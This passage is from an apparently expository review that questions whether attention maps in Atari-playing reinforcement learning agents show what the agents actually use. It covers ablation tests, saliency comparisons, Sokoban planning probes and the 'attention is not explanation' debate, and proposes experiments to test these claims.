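To test this, a researcher could save the game and the agent's internal state at many moments when attention rests on a spot beside the ship, then replay each moment with different bullets. In one version, the bullet falls through the spot. In another, it first appears below the spot and ends up where the first bullet did. In a third, it falls towards the spot but vanishes before reaching it. If the spot acts as a trip wire, the agent should dodge only when the bullet crosses it. If the agent tracks bullets continuously, it should also react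 to the bullet that appears below the spot, and may start moving before the third bullet vanishes. Each cell draws on a wide patch of the frame, so the bullets would have to appear and vanish well clear of the spot.

A further test would let the bullet cross but set the attention weights at the spot to zero in every head, rescaling the rest to sum to one. If the agent still dodged, it must have got the information elsewhere. Restoring the agent's saved internal state before each replay would keep it from remembering earlier interventions, a problem Atrey and colleagues raise for agents with memory. The result would be a dodge rate for each condition, ideally for several separately trained agents.

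Researchers can already change Atari games with tools such as *HackAtari* (2024), which provides 50 variations on 16 games, although the trip-wire test would need control over individual bullets. Such changes often expose weaknesses that don't show up in ordinary play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, chosen to simplify the original tasks, and performance dropped on most of them.

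### Stronger evidence of planning

For planning, the most useful comparison is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied an agent that plays Sokoban without an explicit model of the game. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent consists mainly of three convolutional LSTM layers, which run three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues counted the agent as planning only if it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it did. They did not use saliency maps because they thought these depended too much on subjective interpretation.

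Bush and colleagues began with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activations. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Probes that read the agent's memory did far better than probes that read the raw board. This comparison matters because a probe might work out the route itself instead of reading it from the agent's memory. The decoded plans also became more accurate when the agent was made to wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if it used the time to search.

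A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so they also intervened on the agent's memory. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory along the short route and its pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns from untrained, random probes of similar size.

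| Route changed | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five probes and 200 levels, which were made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Results for the random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The trained probes still did better in every comparison, and they usually made the agent carry out a plan the researchers had chosen.

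The bright trails in Ms. Pac-Man have no such support, because Mott and colleagues did not check whether the agent's memory predicts its route better than the frame does, or whether changing a supposed plan changes the route. The vision core's memory is also a grid, so researchers could try similar probes on it. Bush and colleagues probed another agent of the Sokoban type on a related game, Mini PacMan. They found little sign that it represented its whole future path. Probes limited to the next 16 steps had some success, though their scores were still relatively low, and the researchers reported no interventions.

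*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced part of the planning process in a similar network that plays Sokoban. Particular channels in the network's memory store the future moves of boxes. The filters between these channels extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. Negative values can also spread back along a plan and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative take its place.

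## Whether the maps show what the agent uses

The attention bottleneck guarantees that a cell with zero weight in a head's map adds nothing to that head's answer at that step, because the answer is a weighted sum over the grid. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but a weight can be so close to zero that the cell makes no practical difference.

The guarantee covers only one head at one step. Another head may attend to the same cell, or the policy core may retain information about it from earlier steps. The guarantee also doesn't mean that a bright cell matters much, because a cell's contribution depends on its entry in the value tensor as well as its weight. If a cell with a weight of 0.1 has the value 20 in some channel, and a cell with a weight of 0.9 has the value 1, the dim cell contributes 2 and the bright one only 0.9. The layers after the bottleneck may then make no use of that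 channel. To show that particular pixels caused an action, a researcher therefore needs to know which pixels influenced the attended cell and how the policy core used the answer.

### Removing the weakly attended cells

Mott and colleagues tested whether the dim areas of the maps matter by removing them while trained agents played four games. At every step, they set to zero any of a head's weights below a tenth of that head's highest weight, then rescaled the rest to sum to one. If the highest weight was 0.4, for example, a cell with 0.03 would drop out and a cell with 0.05 would stay. The agents played each game 15 times with this change and 15 times without it.

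| Game | Score with the cut, relative to the original | Range of two errors either side |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% | 66% to 110% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% | 63% to 115% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% | 58% to 174% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% | 74% to 122% |

Mott and colleagues conclude that performance does not degrade, and that people can rely on the maps to see what information the agent is using. The errors are small enough to rule out a collapse in performance, but too large to rule out a loss of a third on Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man. If the cut has the same relative effect on all four games, the combined result is about 93% ± 7%, which is compatible with both no loss and a loss of a fifth.

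The test supports ignoring the faint areas of a map, since the agent plays roughly as well with only the remaining cells. But it doesn't show that the agent needs the brightest cells, because Mott and colleagues never removed those. They also don't report how much weight the cut removed. In the two frames for which they plot the weights, some heads are sharply peaked and others diffuse. The cut removes almost nothing from a sharply peaked head, so we can learn little about that head from an unchanged score.

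### Agreement with saliency maps

Saliency maps test the link between pixels and outputs more directly, because making them requires blurring the picture. Mott and colleagues made separate maps of the policy and the value estimate on a frame of Ms. Pac-Man, for both the attention agent and the feedforward baseline.

The policies of both agents were sensitive mainly to the area around Ms. Pac-Man. The attention agent's saliency map was sharper and matched the area that one of its heads attended to. The value estimates differed more. The baseline's depended mostly on the displayed score, whereas the attention agent's depended on corridors further ahead, which another head attended to.

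This is good evidence that attended regions affect the outputs, but it weakens two of Mott and colleagues' interpretations. They describe the bright trails along the corridors as forward planning, yet the head that looked furthest ahead mattered mainly for the value estimate. In this kind of agent, the value estimate helps train the policy but isn't used directly to choose moves. So the agent may have been predicting how well the game would go rather than picking a route, although the policy could have used the same information because it shares every layer except the last with the value estimate. Mott and colleagues also say that agents attend to the score because it matters for the value estimate. In this example, the score mattered for the baseline's value estimate but not for the attention agent's.

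Mott et al. compared the maps by eye and didn't calculate how well the maps overlap. They conclude that the far-looking head "contributes directly to the value estimate", but blurring changes the input to all four heads at once. Replacing one head's answer while leaving the other three alone would test that claim better.

### How much of the screen a cell covers

Each cell draws on far more of the screen than the 8 × 8 pixels beneath it. How much more follows from the layer sizes:

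reach after a layer = reach before it + (window width − 1) × spacing of its inputs

The spacing is the distance in pixels between neighbouring inputs. The first convolution moves its window four pixels at a time, so its outputs are four pixels apart. The second moves its window two of those outputs at a time, so its outputs are eight pixels apart.

| Layer | Window width | Spacing of inputs | Reach in pixels |
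|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8 | 1 | 1 + 7 × 1 = 8 |
| Second convolution | 4 | 4 | 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 |
| Convolutional LSTM, current step | 3 | 8 | 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 |
| Convolutional LSTM, previous step | 3 | 8 | 36 + 2 × 8 = 52 |

A patch of 36 × 36 pixels has about 20 times the area of the 8 × 8 block. Each step back in time adds another 16 pixels to the patch's width and height, because the LSTM's memory can pass information one cell further in every direction. After 25 steps, or 100 frames, information can cross the height of the grid. These are upper limits, and a trained agent may keep most of a cell's content local. But the guarantee about zero weights applies to cells, not to the pixels beneath them. A ghost under a dark cell can still affect the answer through a bright cell nearby.

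Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) raise a related problem in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, using the attention agent as an example. They say it is hard to tell whether a decision depends only on the highlighted information or also on what directed the attention there. The agent computes its attention weights from the whole observation and its memory, but an explanation based on the map leaves that computation out. Suppose a ghost appears on the left and the policy core then queries the corridor on the right. At the next step, the map is bright on the right and dark over the ghost, even though the ghost is the reason for looking right and perhaps for the turn that follows.

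### Shifted and unreadable maps

Each cell covers a wide area, which also makes it harder to tell which object a bright spot corresponds to. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Tien Pham and Angelo Cangelosi report the same kind of shift in River Raid as in Space Invaders. One head's attention to a fuel tank falls to the left of the tank, and another head has several bright spots around the tank. The attention agent's windows overlap so much that each pixel falls within about 20 of them, and the brightest cell need not be the one over the object.

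Pham and Cangelosi also derive a formula for the displacement, which includes a drift that grows across the screen. The drift hardly applies to the attention agent, because it arises when the filters stop at the edge of the picture. That would give the agent a grid of 24 × 18 cells, but its actual grid is 27 × 20, which fits the 210 × 160 screen at almost exactly eight pixels per cell.

In other cases, such as one head in Atlantis and one in James Bond, Pham and Cangelosi could not connect the attention to anything in the game. They judged the maps by eye and point out that no standard benchmark for interpretability exists. Chopper Command is the weakest of their four examples of hard-to-read maps. They picked games with a score above 10%, and the attention agent only just reaches that in Chopper Command. An agent that has barely learned a game may have no strategy for its maps to show.

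Their own agent avoids the shift by using non-overlapping windows until it has computed the attention map. This makes the map easier to read, but doesn't show that the agent uses the areas that are bright on it.

### Objects the agent notices but does not need

An agent may respond to an object that it doesn't need in order to play well. Danesh and colleagues found many such cases in agents that had a recurrent memory but no attention mechanism. They used seven Atari games, including all four from Mott and colleagues' cut-off test. The versions they used were deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same result.

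They first converted each agent into a finite-state machine, in which each state has a fixed action and the current screen determines which state comes next. To build it, they trained small networks to compress the agent's memory and its view of the screen into codes of −1, 0 and 1. Most states led to only one other state. Those with several possible successors were decision points, where the screen affected what the agent did.

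Danesh and colleagues then tried removing the branches at each decision point, starting with the least used, and restored a branch if the score fell. Whenever the machine would have taken a removed branch, it took the most used one instead. In all seven games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, which left a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen. The machine for Ms. Pac-Man went from 34 decision points to none, and its score rose from 3,060 to 3,080. They got the same result with stronger agents trained by a version of R2D2.

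A map can be misleading in such a case, as an example from Pong shows. The ball's starting position differed very slightly between odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each, although either routine would have worked. At one decision point, a saliency method highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which wrongly suggests that the agent was working out how to return the ball.

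A successful fixed sequence of moves doesn't show that the original agent ignored the screen. In a deterministic game, anyone can record an agent's moves and replay them for the same score, however much the agent relied on the screen the first time. Most of the original machines did have decision points. The pruning shows only that where the screen changed what the agent did, the agent could have succeeded without those changes. So even if a ghost affects an agent's move, the agent is not necessarily avoiding the ghost.

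It also doesn't follow that the attention agent plays a memorised sequence of actions. Its design is different, and its scores varied between runs in the cut-off test, so something in the set-up was random, though perhaps only the agent's choice of actions. Randomness makes a memorised sequence less reliable. In Lunar Lander, a landing task with random variation, Danesh and colleagues could remove only 19 of 249 decision points from one of their machines. They also report that their method did not produce readable machines for Atari games with randomness. The extra-fish test in Seaquest shows that the attention agent can react to something new on the screen, but it doesn't measure how much the agent's usual score depends on such reactions.

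### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, language researchers had a similar argument about models in which an LSTM reads a text in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each word. Such a model averages these lists using attention weights, and a final layer uses the average to predict, for example, whether a film review is positive.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether the weights in such models are faithful, meaning that they reflect what determined the output. They first compared the weights with other measures of each word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they left the word out, and found weak agreement. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that processes each word separately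 before averaging. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM weakened the agreement, because it lets every word influence the numbers stored at every other word.

They also changed the attention weights of trained models. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, and a search often found very different weights that gave almost the same output. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but the prediction was just as negative when the weights emphasised "was".

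Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. A model's attention layer is trained together with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand may be ones the model would never produce. A second possible explanation also doesn't make the first one false. They instead trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

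Wiegreffe and Pinter then used both sets of weights to guide a simple model that reads each word on its own. On film reviews, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights had evidently picked out useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore distinguish a plausible explanation from a faithful one, and warn against treating attention as the single faithful explanation of a prediction.

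This criticism could still apply to Mott and colleagues' agent despite its attention bottleneck, because the text models had one too. Their final layer received only the weighted summary. How far the earlier layers mix information matters more. The agent's vision core mixes only nearby parts of the current frame, which is less than an LSTM does with a whole text, but its memory spreads information further over time.

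The shuffling result applies less well to this agent, because each entry in its value tensor includes the cell's position. Moving the weights between cells therefore changes the answer even if the cells look alike, though the policy may not change.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word the same weight. On one set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights could hardly explain the model's success. The closest equivalent for the attention agent is the comparison with the two bottom-up variants, which usually did worse but matched it in Enduro. The strategies that Mott and colleagues describe in Enduro, where they separated content from position, may therefore not be necessary for the score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained their models from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance, which Mott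 and colleagues did not do.

### Newer evidence from transformers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They covered the object the robot was meant to handle with the image's average colour and measured how much this changed the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes the movement. They then altered the last third of the layers so that updates from earlier layers carried more weight. In one model, the relative change from covering the object rose from 0.056 to 0.087. Covering background areas of similar size had a smaller effect. Yet the attention maps and the share of attention on the object stayed much the same.

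Two models can therefore have nearly identical attention maps but depend on an object to different degrees. This is less surprising in a transformer than it would be in the attention agent, because a transformer's hidden state carries information past each attention step, while the attention agent has no such bypass for the current frame. But the agent's policy core could also rely heavily or only slightly on the same answers, and its maps would not show the difference at that step.

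Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VAttnPO*, found a closer link between attention and behaviour in a model that reasons in writing before it answers a question about a picture. They gave the model the correct answer and defined the relevant part of the picture as the 20% that received the most attention. They then ranked the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's reasoning by how much attention went to that part, and hid about 15% of them from the rest of the computation.

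Hiding the tokens with the most attention to the relevant part lowered the probability of the model's original answer more than hiding other tokens did. Across 1,429 responses to 200 questions, the average difference was 0.96 standard deviations compared with the tokens with the least attention, 1.01 compared with random tokens and 0.85 compared with tokens at similar positions in the text. These results fit Zheng and colleagues' view that attention is neither a causal explanation nor arbitrary with respect to behaviour. They hid parts of the reasoning, not the picture, so they did not show that the model used the image regions it attended to. A similar comparison would still be a useful addition to Mott and colleagues' cut-off test. It would remove the brightest cells in some runs and an equal number of other cells in others, to see which lowers the score more.
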